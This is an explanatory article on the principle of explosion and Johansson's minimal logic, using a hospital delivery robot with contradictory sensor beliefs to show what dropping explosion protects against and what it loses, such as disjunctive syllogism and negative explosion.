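# Contradictory beliefs in an AI agent: what rejecting explosion and adopting minimal logic can and cannot secure

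## Contradictory beliefs, explosion and minimal logic

The principle of explosion is the rule that a statement and its negation together entail every statement. Its Latin name is *ex falso quodlibet*, "from the false, anything". The principle holds in classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics and computing, and in intuitionistic logic, a weaker system in which a statement counts as true only once someone has proved it. Minimal logic, which the Norwegian mathematician Ingebrigt Johansson published in 1937, is intuitionistic logic without explosion.

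The principle matters to the design of any artificial agent that stores beliefs as statements and reasons from them. If two of the agent's beliefs contradict each other, then under explosion its beliefs support every conclusion, including the dangerous ones. The most direct remedy is minimal logic, which leaves out explosion and keeps the rest of the logic.

### How an agent comes to contradict itself

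A store of beliefs can become contradictory in ordinary ways. For computer databases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) mentions data-entry mistakes and the use of several sources. Contradictions can also come from faulty sensors, or from learned rules that clash in a case the training never covered. For example, one rule may imply that the doors on a delivery route stand open during the day, and another that fire doors stay shut. These rules conflict when a delivery route passes through a fire door.

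An agent cannot rely only on deleting contradictions as they turn up. No algorithm can decide, for every set of statements in a language with "all" and "some", whether the set is consistent. Some contradictions will therefore stay hidden, and a query may involve one before anyone has noticed it. Other contradictory beliefs are reasonable to hold. In the paradox of the preface, an author who has checked every claim in a long book believes each of them, but also believes that at least one is false, because long books almost always contain errors.

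Take a hospital delivery robot with five beliefs:

- D: the east door is open.
- Not D: the east door is not open.
- C: the battery is charged.
- C implies M: if the battery is charged, the robot can move.
- Not P implies G: if nobody is in the corridor, go at full speed. (P is the statement that somebody is there.)

The robot got the first belief from the door's own sensor and the second from a ceiling camera. The other three beliefs are sound. Let T be the statement that the ward is on fire. None of the robot's beliefs is related to T.

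### Entailment, closure and triviality

Beliefs entail a statement when it follows from them by the rules of the logic in use. C and "C implies M" entail M by modus ponens, the rule that infers B from A and "A implies B". The robot may never have drawn this conclusion. To set aside such gaps, logicians often assume deductive closure, the idealisation that an agent believes everything its beliefs entail. No machine satisfies it, since even a single belief has infinitely many consequences. It is still useful as a worst case, because it covers every conclusion the agent might reach by following the rules.

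Beliefs are *inconsistent* when they entail both some statement and its negation, and *trivial* when they entail every statement. Trivial beliefs are always inconsistent. Explosion is the principle that inconsistent beliefs are also always trivial, and whether it holds depends on the logic.

In practice, an inconsistent robot has a problem with one door. A trivial robot would answer yes to any question, including whether the door is open, whether it is shut, whether the ward is on fire and whether it is not on fire, so its beliefs would be no guide to anything.

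Scientists have worked with inconsistency of the first kind. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy, yet the theory also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that an orbiting electron must radiate. Physicists did not infer arbitrary claims about electrons from this contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as a reason to think that the logic behind the theory was not explosive. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the physicists might have accepted explosion but declined to use the two halves of the theory together.

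### The proof that a contradiction entails everything

Explosion can look like a quirk of definition. It has a proof, though, and a short one. From the robot's first two beliefs it runs as follows:

1. D. (A belief of the robot.)
2. Not D. (A belief of the robot.)
3. D or T. (From line 1, by disjunction introduction: from any statement, infer that it or some other statement holds.)
4. T. (From lines 3 and 2, by disjunctive syllogism: from "A or B" and "not A", infer B.)

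So the ward is on fire. People take each of these steps every day. Line 3 is weaker than line 1, so inferring it seems safe. Line 4 follows by elimination, as when someone looking for a lost key rules out one pocket and tries the other. The steps cause trouble together because line 3 relies on D being true and line 4 relies on D being false. T could be any statement, so the same four lines can also be used to derive "the ward is not on fire".

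The argument is named after the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, who published it in modern form in 1932, but William of Soissons discovered it in twelfth-century Paris. The Reasoner (2022), describing a paper by Enrico Donato, dates the discovery and a good deal of discussion to early in that century. William belonged to the Parvipontani, the school of Adam of the Little Bridge, who held that an inference is valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Explosion hardly needs a proof under that test, because the premises "D" and "not D" can never both be true, and so can never both be true while T is false.

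Peter Abelard, the best-known logician of the period, had also required the sense of an inference's premises to contain the sense of its conclusion. No statement about a door contains one about a fire. Alberic of Paris raised a difficulty for Abelard's account in the 1130s, but the idea behind the account survived, and in the late fifteenth century a school at Cologne rejected explosion by rejecting disjunctive syllogism, the step to line 4.

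Other medieval logicians avoided the effects of the principle by screening premises, without changing the logic. Binini (2022), in *Logic and Modalities in the Late Middle Ages*, describes a form of disputation in which one party concedes an impossible statement, such as "a man is a donkey", and both then work out what follows. Those who allowed this often required that the statement entail no contradiction. Database engineers use a similar policy.

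Nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion. It became orthodox only in the late nineteenth century, when George Boole, Gottlob Frege and their successors gave logic its mathematical form.

### Classical, intuitionistic and minimal logic

The three logics are easiest to compare if "not A" is short for "A implies ⊥", where ⊥ (falsum) is a constant that stands for absurdity. The robot's second belief then means that if the east door is open, absurdity follows. Together with D, this belief yields ⊥ by modus ponens. All three logics allow this step, but they differ over what an agent may conclude once it has derived ⊥.

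Heerkens (2018), in *Studies in Minimal Mathematics*, sets out minimal logic as rules for introducing and using each connective. "A and B" follows from A and B together, and each part follows from "A and B". "A or B" follows from A. If C follows from A and also from B, then C follows from "A or B" (reasoning by cases). B follows from A and "A implies B". If B can be derived from the assumption A, then "A implies B" follows without that assumption (conditional proof). Further rules cover "all" and "some". None of these rules mentions ⊥, so ⊥ behaves like any other propositional letter.

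Intuitionistic logic adds to minimal logic the rule that anything follows from ⊥. Classical logic also lets us infer A from "not not A". Intuitionists reject this second rule because it makes "A or not A" provable for every A. They hold that proving "A or B" requires proving one of the two, so proving "A or not A" for every A would require a general method for settling every mathematical question, and nobody has one.

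| Principle | Form | Classical | Intuitionistic | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | from A and not A, infer B | yes | yes | no |
| Excluded middle | A or not A | yes | no | no |
| Double negation introduction | from A, infer not not A | yes | yes | yes |
| Double negation elimination | from not not A, infer A | yes | no | no |
| Non-contradiction | not (A and not A) | yes | yes | yes |
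| Disjunctive syllogism | from A or B and not A, infer B | yes | yes | no |

The two rows with three yeses depend only on implication. Given the assumptions D and "D implies ⊥", modus ponens gives ⊥. Dropping the second assumption by conditional proof gives "(D implies ⊥) implies ⊥", which is "not not D". The same steps, starting from the single assumption "D and not D", prove "not (D and not D)".

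Disjunctive syllogism fails in minimal logic because it depends on explosion. Suppose "D or T" and "not D" hold, and reason by cases. In the second case, T already holds. In the first, D and "not D" give ⊥, and only explosion leads from there to T. So explosion yields disjunctive syllogism, and William's four-line medieval proof shows that disjunctive syllogism yields explosion. Johansson knew that the two are interderivable, as von Plato (2015) recounts in *invention of minimal logic*. William's proof therefore gives someone who already doubts explosion no reason to accept it, because the last step relies on a rule as strong as the conclusion. The proof does show that an agent that gives up explosion and keeps the other rules must also give up disjunctive syllogism.

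*Classifying Material Implications over Minimal Logic* (Diener and McKubre-Jordens, 2016) sorts a range of principles, including double negation elimination, by which ones imply which others when minimal logic is the starting point. Double negation elimination implies explosion. Given ⊥, conditional proof gives "not T implies ⊥", since ⊥ holds whatever one assumes. That statement is "not not T", and eliminating the double negation gives T. Excluded middle does not imply explosion. If an engineer deletes the explosion rule from a classical reasoner but keeps double negation elimination, the reasoner can still derive everything it could before.

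### From Kolmogorov to Johansson

Intuitionistic logic grew out of the work of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that mathematics consists of mental constructions and that logic merely describes their patterns. In 1925, Andrei Kolmogorov became the first to publish axioms for part of this logic, with five axioms for implication and negation. He left out explosion, which he said had no intuitive foundation because it makes a claim about what would follow from something impossible.

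The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic* (2008) objects to that reasoning. Kolmogorov kept the axiom "A implies (B implies A)", which is also a claim about what follows from B, whether or not B is possible. His stated reason, applied consistently, would have required him to reject that axiom too. Kolmogorov's paper was in Russian and, according to *Intuitionistic Mathematics and Logic* (2020), attracted little or no attention in western Europe.

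In 1930, Brouwer's student Arend Heyting published the system that became standard, which included explosion in the form "not A implies (A implies B)". He defended this briefly, arguing that if someone has proved "A implies B" and A later turns out to be false, the implication should remain correct.

Johansson, who worked mostly in geometry and topology, came across Heyting's paper by accident and wrote to him on 29 August 1935. Six letters and a postcard followed, the last on 28 January 1936. Johansson wrote of "the magic works of a contradiction". In the second letter, he agreed that a proved implication from A to B should still hold after A is refuted, but objected that Heyting's axiom also makes B derivable from A once "not A" is proved, even if the two had no previous connection. This, he wrote, contradicted his intuition "in the most violent way" (translation from the Stanford Encyclopedia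 of Philosophy's *Objections to the Proof Interpretation*).

Heyting replied by explaining what he meant by "implies". One establishes "A implies B" either by reducing the problem of solving B to that of solving A, or by showing that A has no solution. On this reading, the robot's evidence that the door is not open would be enough to establish "if the door is open, the ward is on fire". By November Johansson had conceded that the dispute was a matter of preferring a stricter implication, and claimed only that minimal logic showed such an implication to be workable.

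The two readings are closely related. Heyting noted in the margin of one letter that his "A implies B" corresponds to Johansson's "A implies (B or ⊥)". Van der Molen (2016), in *The Johansson/Heyting letters and the birth of minimal logic*, spells out the translation this suggests, which makes a similar change for "all". A statement is provable in intuitionistic logic exactly when its translation is provable in minimal logic. Minimal logic can therefore reproduce intuitionistic reasoning, with "or ⊥" added wherever a conclusion might depend on a contradiction.

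In a 1956 textbook, Heyting tried again to justify explosion. He suggested that a refutation of A can in a sense count as a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B, since no proof of A can exist. Heerkens cites the philosopher Mark van Atten's objection that this matches neither Heyting's own account of constructions nor Kolmogorov's, and van der Molen finds it unclear how the method would produce a proof of B. Johansson seems to have had the better case on the narrow question of whether Brouwer's ideas require explosion.

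Johansson published *Der Minimalkalkül, ein reduzierter intuitionistischer Formalismus* in 1937 in *Compositio Mathematica*, which Brouwer edited. He removed the explosion axiom from Heyting's intuitionistic logic and checked which theorems could no longer be proved. Every theorem without negation keeps its original proof. Nine theorems with negation become unprovable, but weaker versions of eight of them can still be proved. Johansson also gave a second formulation, now used in textbooks, which has a primitive sign for absurdity and defines "not A" as "A implies absurdity".

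Johansson worried about losing disjunctive syllogism from the first letter on, and the paper offers a substitute. Suppose logic alone proves both "A or B" and "not A". In minimal logic, as in intuitionistic logic, a proof of "A or B" guarantees a proof of A or a proof of B. A proof of A would contradict "not A", and the logic is consistent, so there must be a proof of B. The step from the two theorems to B is therefore safe, even though no rule of the system permits it.

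That repair doesn't help the robot. It applies to theorems and works only because they are consistent with one another, whereas the robot's beliefs about the door, D and "not D", contradict each other. Johansson designed minimal logic for axiom systems that he hoped were free of contradiction, and its tolerance of actual contradictions was a by-product. Specialists in inconsistent theories took up minimal logic later, with reservations. *Proof Theory for Positive Logic with Weak Negation* (Bílková and Colacito, 2019) records the main reservation, which is that the negation of every statement still follows from D and "not D", even though T no longer does.

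### Tolerating a contradiction and believing one

A logic in which explosion fails is called *paraconsistent*, a word that the Peruvian philosopher Francisco Miró Quesada coined in 1976. Minimal logic is paraconsistent, and so are many systems that have little else in common with it, since the definition requires only that explosion fail.

Critics of paraconsistent logic have tended to confuse it with dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. The usual candidate for a true contradiction is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is not true and not true if it is. A logic is paraconsistent if contradictory premises do not entail every conclusion, and someone can want such a logic without believing that any contradiction is true. For example, unreliable door sensors may give an agent contradictory beliefs about whether a door is open, and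 its designer may want to prevent it from inferring arbitrary conclusions from them.

Dialetheists generally need a paraconsistent logic, because if they accepted explosion they would have to accept every statement as true. But someone can use such a logic without believing that any contradiction is true. Minimal logic even proves "not (A and not A)" for every A, though an agent using it may still have been told both A and "not A".

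The robot's engineers can simply hold that the east door is either open or shut, and that either the sensor or the camera is wrong. Until somebody checks the door, they want the robot to keep concluding M from the state of its battery and not to raise a fire alarm.

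## What dropping explosion stops, and what the agent keeps and loses

Researchers who model agents often drop explosion because of cases like the robot's. *Efficient Decision Procedures for RNmatrix Semantics* (2026) observes that agents may hold inconsistent beliefs without accepting everything. *Qiana* (2026), which presents a formal language for describing what people believe, illustrates this with Romeo, who believes that Juliet is dead, that she has a pulse, that anything with a pulse is alive, and that nothing is both alive and dead. In Qiana it follows that he believes she is dead and also believes she is not, but it does not follow that he believes everything. Qiana blocks explosion only among the beliefs that a theory describes. If the theory's own premises contradict each other, everything still follows from them. Minimal logic blocks explosion from the reasoner's own premises as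 well.

### Why the robot does not conclude that there is a fire

T does not follow from the robot's beliefs if we can give each letter a truth value so that all five beliefs are true, T is false, and the rules of minimal logic never lead from truths to a falsehood. No rule of minimal logic mentions ⊥, so ⊥ can have either value, like any other letter. One such assignment makes D, C, M, G and ⊥ true and T false, and P can have either value. "And", "or" and "implies" keep their usual truth tables, so an implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false.

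| Belief | In full | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| D | D | D is true |
| not D | D implies ⊥ | ⊥ is true |
| C | C | C is true |
| C implies M | C implies M | M is true |
| not P implies G | (P implies ⊥) implies G | G is true |

Every rule of minimal logic leads from true statements to true statements under these tables. Since T is false, it cannot be derived from the five beliefs. The argument fails for intuitionistic logic, because the explosion rule would lead from ⊥, which is true here, to T.

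Minimal logic allows absurdity to be true, strange as that may seem. Ariola, Herbelin and Sabry (2005), in *A Proof-Theoretic Foundation of Abortive Continuations*, point out that ⊥ in minimal logic is absurd only in name and "could essentially be interpreted by any formula, even a true one". The algebraic models in *Interpolation in Non-Classical Logics* (2025) also allow any interpretation of ⊥. The truth values above only test which conclusions the rules can reach, and do not describe a possible hospital.

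The protection extends beyond fires. Valencia Vizcaíno (2013), in *Relations between ex falso, tertium non datur, and double negation elimination*, proved that a statement without connectives follows from a set of beliefs only if it occurs in one of them outside every negation. His proof works by simplifying derivations, but for a single letter T, truth tables give a shorter one. Suppose T is false and every other letter is true, including ⊥. Every negation is then true, because it is an implication that ends in ⊥, and so is anything built from true parts with "and", "or" and "implies". So if T occurs only inside negations, or not at all, every belief is true while T is false, which means T does not follow from the beliefs, however many contradictions they contain.

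A real hospital robot would have beliefs about fires, such as "if the smoke detector sounds, the ward is on fire". A second guarantee covers many cases like this. A statement is *positive* if it contains neither negation nor ⊥. If each of an agent's beliefs is either positive or the negation of something, then every positive conclusion the agent can reach follows from its positive beliefs alone.

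This holds because any derivation of a positive conclusion stays correct when ⊥ is replaced throughout with "C implies C", since no rule mentions ⊥. The positive beliefs and the conclusion do not change. Each negated belief "not A" becomes "A implies (C implies C)", which is provable without premises, so the derivation no longer needs it as a belief. The contradiction about the door therefore cannot lead the robot to conclude that there is a fire unless its positive beliefs already entail one. This guarantee does not cover the robot's rule "not P implies G", because that rule is an implication containing a negation, and such rules cause separate problems.

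### What the robot can still infer

M still follows from C and "C implies M" by modus ponens, and the robot can use its rules for "and", "or", "implies", "all" and "some" as before. Heerkens shows that minimal logic also keeps the propositional theorems of intuitionistic logic that use "and", "or" and "not" but no "implies". The two logics therefore disagree only about propositional theorems that combine implication with negation. This result does not extend to conclusions drawn from premises, as the loss of disjunctive syllogism shows.

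Dropping explosion also preserves distinctions that a contradiction would otherwise erase. Using two letters and the connectives "and" and "not", Heerkens counts 23 statements in intuitionistic logic and 26 in minimal logic, treating equivalent statements as one. The three extra statements use "and" to join ⊥ to the first letter, the second, or both. Explosion makes all three equivalent to ⊥. In minimal logic, "⊥ and the battery is charged" carries more information than "⊥", so a robot that has found a contradiction can still distinguish between a charged battery and a flat one. Adding implication raises the counts to 2,134 in intuitionistic logic and more than 623 trillion in minimal logic.

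### The laws of negation that remain

Besides non-contradiction and double negation introduction, whose proofs need only implication, minimal logic keeps three other familiar laws of negation:

- Refutation: if the assumption A leads to ⊥, infer "not A". This is conditional proof with ⊥ as the conclusion.
- Triple negation, from "not not not A" to "not A": assume A. Double negation introduction gives "not not A", which clashes with "not not not A" and so refutes A.
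- Contraposition, from "A implies B" to "not B implies not A": given "A implies B" and "not B", assume A. Then B follows, which clashes with "not B" and so refutes A.

Contraposition lets the robot diagnose faults. If it finds it cannot move, it can infer from "C implies M" that the battery is not charged. The triple negation law keeps stored beliefs short, since the robot can reduce three or more negations in a row to one or two. Refutation lets it rule out a hypothesis by deriving a contradiction. This is informative only if the contradiction comes from the hypothesis and not from beliefs the robot already had.

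The robot can also detect that its beliefs contradict each other. D and "not D" give ⊥, and the beliefs used in that derivation show where to look, here the door sensor and the ceiling camera. A monitoring program could watch for ⊥ and alert someone to check the door. This would also work in an explosive logic, but the robot would have no usable conclusions until somebody repaired its beliefs. With minimal logic, it can still rely on M in the meantime.

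The law of non-contradiction does not prevent the robot from believing both D and "not D". Under deductive closure the robot also believes "not (D and not D)", and all three are true under the truth values used above. *Effects of the Strict-Tolerant Approach on Intuitionistic and Minimal Logic* (Barroso-Nascimento and Mejia, 2025) counts a statement as false when its negation is true. On this definition a statement can be both true and false in a model of minimal logic, but never in a model of intuitionistic logic. To drop D or "not D", the robot needs a separate procedure for revising beliefs, and the law of non-contradiction does not determine which of the two to drop.

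### The parcel on the second shelf

The main inference an agent loses under minimal logic is disjunctive syllogism, which is interderivable with explosion. Suppose the robot believes that a parcel is on shelf 1 or shelf 2, and that it is not on shelf 1. A person would look on shelf 2, but the robot cannot infer that the parcel is there. It can reason by cases to "shelf 2 or ⊥", because the shelf 1 case leads to ⊥. If it also assumes "not shelf 2", both cases lead to ⊥, so it can conclude "not not shelf 2".

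The robot cannot conclude "shelf 2", because both of its beliefs about the parcel are true when "shelf 1" and ⊥ are true and "shelf 2" is false. Adding a rule such as "if the parcel is on shelf 2, go to shelf 2" does not help. Two uses of contraposition turn "not not shelf 2" into "not not go to shelf 2", and a program that acts only on the plain instruction "go to shelf 2" will not move the robot.

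These beliefs about the parcel are consistent, so the loss also affects agents that have never contradicted themselves. The loss and the protection against fires both arise because, in minimal logic, negated beliefs contribute nothing to positive conclusions unless they feed into a rule such as "not P implies G". This makes "not D" harmless, but it also makes "not shelf 1" useless for finding the parcel. The rules apply to both in the same way, even though another belief contradicts "not D" and none contradicts "not shelf 1".

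According to van der Molen, Johansson noted in his first letter to Heyting that disjunctive syllogism survives when its conclusion is a negation, and asked whether Heyting thought it absolutely necessary to keep it for positive conclusions. An agent that searches or diagnoses by elimination can hardly do without those positive conclusions. Ariola and colleagues note a related loss, that "not A or B" no longer yields "A implies B". Many automated theorem provers store rules in the form "not A or B" and combine them by resolution, which infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". Resolution also fails in minimal logic. If A and ⊥ are true and B and C are false, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. An engineer therefore could not simply run such a prover on the robot's beliefs and expect its inferences to be valid in minimal logic.

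### Keeping the syllogism without explosion

Johansson's substitute rule covers only theorems, so it does not apply to the robot's beliefs about the parcel, which are observations. Pereira, Haeusler and Nascimento (2024) say in *Disjunctive Syllogism without Ex falso* that even the justification of the rule has an air of circularity. Its last step is to conclude that B is provable because either A or B is provable and A is not. This step uses disjunctive syllogism to reason about the logic itself.

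They ask whether the step really depends on explosion, and give the example of a hiker at a fork where a sign marks one branch as a dead end. The hiker takes the other branch without needing to believe that a dead end leads everywhere.

Based on this idea, Pereira and colleagues add a rule for reasoning by cases that the philosopher Neil Tennant first proposed. If one case ends in ⊥, the conclusion of the other case stands. The rule immediately gives "shelf 2", but it also gives explosion. From D the robot infers "D or T". The first case ends in ⊥ because of "not D", and the second case gives T, so the robot can conclude T. To block this, one of their systems bans derivations that introduce an "or" and then immediately reason by cases from it.

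Under the ban, joining two correct derivations may not produce a correct one. The robot may infer "D or T" from D, and it may infer T from "D or T" and "not D", but it may not chain these steps to infer T from D and "not D". Pereira and colleagues concede that this fits badly with ordinary mathematics, where people prove a lemma and then use it. The robot could also break the ban without noticing if it stored "D or T" as a belief, lost track of where it came from, and later used it to infer T.

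Their second system treats a derivation with such detours as a provisional plan. Removing the detours gives either a direct derivation of the same conclusion or a derivation of ⊥. William of Soissons's proof reduces to a derivation of ⊥ from D and "not D", and no longer concludes anything about a fire. The drawback of this system is that the robot can infer "shelf 2" from its two beliefs but cannot prove the corresponding conditional, "if the parcel is on shelf 1 or shelf 2, and not on shelf 1, then it is on shelf 2". *A Kleene-inspired sequent system for a minimal logic of evidence and truth* (2026) takes a different approach, recovering the syllogism only for statements explicitly marked as behaving classically.

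### Which additions bring explosion back

An engineer who finds minimal logic too weak might add other classical principles to it. Diener and McKubre-Jordens worked out which of these restore explosion:

| Principle added to minimal logic | Form | Restores explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| Double negation elimination | not not A implies A | yes |
| Peirce's law | ((A implies B) implies A) implies A | no |
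| Excluded middle | A or not A | no |
| Dirk Gently's principle | (A implies B) or (B implies A) | no |
| Weak excluded middle | not A or not not A | no |

The fourth principle, Dirk Gently's principle, is named after Douglas Adams's fictional detective, who believes that all things are connected. Double negation elimination implies the other four principles. Peirce's law implies the three below it, and excluded middle and Dirk Gently's principle each imply weak excluded middle. No other implications hold between the five.

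A single choice of truth values proves all the "no" entries. If ⊥ is true and T is false, every negation is true, so both versions of excluded middle are true. Peirce's law and Dirk Gently's principle are true under the ordinary truth tables whatever the value of ⊥. But "⊥ implies T" is false. The robot could therefore have all four principles at once without explosion, though none of them would help it find the parcel. Valencia Vizcaíno reaches the same result for excluded middle without truth values, because his theorem about statements outside negations still holds with excluded middle.

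Excluded middle and explosion together give double negation elimination. Suppose "not not A" holds. By excluded middle, either A or "not A" holds. If A holds, we are done. If "not A" holds, it contradicts "not not A" and gives ⊥, from which explosion derives A. In intuitionistic logic, where explosion is always available, excluded middle, Peirce's law and double negation elimination are therefore equivalent. They differ only in minimal logic. Ariola and colleagues found that these differences matter for programming. Under a standard correspondence between proofs and programs, Peirce's law lets a program jump to another point in a computation, but not abort it.

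Explosion can also return in less obvious ways. Classical mathematicians often prove A by assuming "not A" and deriving ⊥. This resembles the refutation rule but includes double negation elimination. It brings explosion back because the robot can assume "not T", derive ⊥ from its beliefs D and "not D", and conclude T. Many automated provers answer queries this way, by adding the negation of the query and searching for a contradiction. Definitions can also bring explosion back. To save on connectives, a programmer might define "A or B" as "not A implies B", which is harmless in classical logic. But then the rule that infers "A or B" from A also infers "not A implies B" from A, which is explosion.

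Adding some formulas to minimal logic restores only part of explosion. Heerkens used a computer to list implications with two letters and at most nine symbols that intuitionistic logic proves and minimal logic does not, and found 29. Adding any one of 11 of them to minimal logic restores explosion completely, while the other 18 produce four different logics between minimal and intuitionistic logic in strength. One of the 18 is "not not (not not A implies A)". With it added, minimal logic proves "not not T" for every classical propositional theorem T, as intuitionistic logic already does.

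Minimal logic alone does not have this property, and explosion itself is a counterexample. Barroso-Nascimento and Mejia prove this with a two-stage model that fits the robot well. At the first stage only the door sensor has reported, so D is true but ⊥ is not. At the second stage the camera has also reported, and both D and ⊥ are true. T is true at neither stage. An implication holds at a stage if, from that stage on, its second part is true whenever its first part is. At the second stage "not D" and D are true but T is not, so "not D implies (D implies T)" fails at both stages. Since this formula never holds, its negation holds at both stages. Its double negation therefore fails at the first stage, because it would require ⊥ to be true there.

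Diener and McKubre-Jordens tentatively suggest that results like these support using minimal logic wherever inconsistency is possible. Their classification shows that much of the rest of classical logic can be kept without explosion, but not that an agent can manage without disjunctive syllogism. Any choice from the table that restores disjunctive syllogism also restores explosion.

Their results concern principles that apply to every statement. An engineer could instead add double negation elimination for one statement at a time. Adding "not not shelf 2 implies shelf 2" would let the robot find the parcel, and T would still not follow from the contradiction about the door. But D and "not D" together entail ⊥, which entails "not not shelf 2", so the robot would conclude from the contradiction that the parcel is on shelf 2, even with no other information about the parcel.

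## Every negated statement still follows from a contradiction

Minimal logic stops the robot from inferring that the ward is on fire, but not from inferring that the ward is *not* on fire. The second inference uses only rules that minimal logic keeps:

1. D. (A belief of the robot.)
2. D implies ⊥. (The belief "not D", written out.)
3. ⊥. (From lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens.)
4. T implies ⊥. (From line 3, by conditional proof: ⊥ holds already, so it also holds on the assumption T.)

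Line 4 is "not T". Any other statement could take the place of T, so a contradiction entails the negation of every statement, a principle called *negative explosion*. Negations are themselves statements, so under deductive closure the robot believes both "not B" and "not not B" for every statement B. If it stores a ban on an action as the negation of that action, it will conclude that every action is forbidden.

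Line 4 depends on the principle "A implies (B implies A)", which Kolmogorov kept when he left out explosion. Johansson's first formulation, where "not" is a basic sign, gives the same result. Its only axiom for negation is that if A implies both B and "not B", then "not A". Given D and "not D", any statement implies both, so the negation of every statement follows.

The contradiction also affects the robot's sound beliefs. The robot believes C, that the battery is charged, and now also believes "not C". The same happens with M and every other conclusion it holds. A monitoring program that searched for pairs of the form "A" and "not A" would therefore report a fault in every belief. To find the real fault, the program would have to trace how the robot derived ⊥.

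In *Subminimal Negation* (2016), Colacito, de Jongh and Vargas show that a theory in minimal logic contains a contradiction exactly when it contains every negated statement. If an agent's beliefs form such a theory, a single contradiction therefore commits it to the negation of every statement. Bílková and Colacito conclude that this property, called negative explosion, "makes negation meaningless in inconsistent theories".

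### What an inconsistent agent still knows

A theorem characterizes exactly which conclusions follow from contradictory beliefs in minimal logic. Let ⊤ be a statement that is provable without premises, such as "C implies C". Suppose an agent's beliefs entail ⊥, and let A be any statement. If we replace every ⊥ with ⊤ in both the beliefs and A, including the ⊥ implicit in each negation, then the original beliefs entail A exactly when the rewritten beliefs entail the rewritten A.

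One direction follows from the familiar fact that derivations in minimal logic stay correct when ⊤ replaces ⊥. For the other, suppose the rewritten beliefs entail the rewritten A. The original beliefs entail both ⊥ and ⊤, so by conditional proof they entail that each implies the other. Given those beliefs, then, replacing ⊥ with ⊤ in a statement gives an equivalent statement. The original beliefs therefore entail all the rewritten ones, which entail the rewritten A, and so they also entail A itself.

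Since "not B" becomes the provable "B implies ⊤", it always follows as a conclusion and rules nothing out as a belief. Positive statements stay the same. For other statements, the effect depends on where the negation stands:

| Belief | What remains when the beliefs are inconsistent |
|---|---|
| not A | nothing |
| A implies not B | nothing |
| not A or B | nothing |
| A and not B | A |
| not A implies B | B |
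| (A and not B) implies E | A implies E |

The third row matters for how an engineer stores rules. In classical logic "not A or B" is equivalent to "A implies B", but in minimal logic a contradiction makes every statement of the first form provable, and so uninformative, without doing the same to the second. In the last row, a rule loses its exception because the contradiction proves that the ward is not in quarantine. "If a delivery is due and the ward is not in quarantine, go in" becomes "if a delivery is due, go in".

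Odintsov's *О негативно эквивалентных расширениях минимальной логики* (2000, "On negatively equivalent extensions of minimal logic") gives a general version of this result, covering minimal logic and every stronger logic in which neither explosion nor ⊥ is a theorem. In each of these logics, ⊥ entails exactly the statements that become provable when one adds ⊥ as an axiom. Odintsov calls the enlarged logic the *negative counterpart* of the original. Every negated statement is a theorem of the negative counterpart, and Odintsov's *The Lattice of Extensions of the Minimal Logic* (2006) describes such a negation as degenerate. Once the robot's two door reports clash, it in effect reasons in the negative counterpart of minimal logic.

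Contradictions are still not all equivalent in minimal logic. The contradiction about the door, "D and not D", entails "not C" but not C, so it does not entail the contradiction about the battery. The *Introduction* (2008) to Odintsov's book quotes the logician David Nelson, who objected that classical and intuitionistic logic make all contradictions equivalent and so leave nothing to study. This difference helps the robot little, because it already believes C on other grounds and so ends up with the contradiction about the battery anyway.

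### From a door to an empty corridor

Replacing ⊥ with ⊤ in the robot's five beliefs makes "not D" trivially true and reduces the rule "not P implies G" to G, which leaves D, C, "C implies M" and G. To derive G from the original beliefs, the robot first gets ⊥ from the two door reports. From ⊥ it infers "P implies ⊥", which is "not P", and the rule then gives G. Because two sensors disagree about the east door, the robot concludes that the corridor is empty and goes at full speed.

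The agent would do the same if it had just seen somebody in the corridor. With P added to its beliefs, it still derives "not P" and G, so it believes both that the corridor is occupied and that it should go at full speed.

G is a positive statement, so minimal logic does not in general stop a contradiction from producing new positive conclusions. T does not follow, because no belief leads from a negation to T. But any rule whose only condition is a negated statement takes effect as soon as the agent derives ⊥, whichever beliefs it derives ⊥ from.

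Engineers naturally write rules such as "start the pump if there is no fault" or "give the drug if the patient is not allergic". In both, the dangerous action depends on something being absent, and any contradiction in the agent's beliefs entails that it is absent. With explosion, the robot would conclude G, T and everything else. Without explosion, it avoids most of these conclusions but still reaches G, the one that could injure somebody.

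Now let K be the statement that a sensor has checked the corridor and found it clear, and replace the robot's rule with "K implies G". This rule is positive, so a contradiction does not change it. The robot can infer G only if it can infer K, and its beliefs do not imply K. The assignment that makes K and G false and D, C, M and ⊥ true confirms this, because it makes all the robot's beliefs true.

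The protection depends on how the robot arrives at K. Suppose it uses the rule "if the sweep has finished and the sensor has not detected anyone, the corridor is clear". A contradiction about the door implies that the sensor has not detected anyone, so the robot concludes that the corridor is clear after every finished sweep. To be safe, the robot has to derive K from a signal that the sensor sends when it finds the corridor clear, not from the absence of a warning.

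### Weaker kinds of negation

One possible remedy is to weaken "not" and leave "and", "or" and "implies" as they are. Colacito and colleagues treat "not" as a basic sign, study what follows from particular laws about it, and find that contraposition alone is enough for negative explosion. From D, the robot infers "T implies D", since D holds anyway. Contraposition turns this into "not D implies not T". Since the robot also believes "not D", it infers "not T".

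Bílková and Colacito accordingly call contraposition one of the main sources of explosiveness in minimal logic. They compare four logics, each of which proves everything the one before it proves and more:

| Logic | Laws for "not" | Contraposition | Negative explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | if A and B are equivalent, so are not A and not B | no | no |
| NeF | the law of N, and negative explosion | no | yes |
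| CoPC | contraposition | yes | yes |
| Minimal logic | contraposition, and absorption: if A implies not A, then not A | yes | yes |

Contraposition does not imply absorption. If every negated statement is false, whatever it negates, then contraposition is true for all statements, but absorption fails whenever A is false. Double negation introduction fails too, so CoPC lacks this familiar law but still has negative explosion.

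Giving up contraposition is not enough either, because NeF lacks it and has negative explosion as an axiom. Of the four logics, only N avoids negative explosion. Its one law is so weak that "not A" could mean the same as A, which makes its negation a poor way to record that a door is shut. If "not A" does mean the same as A, and D is true and T is false, then "not D" is true and "not T" is false, so negative explosion fails.

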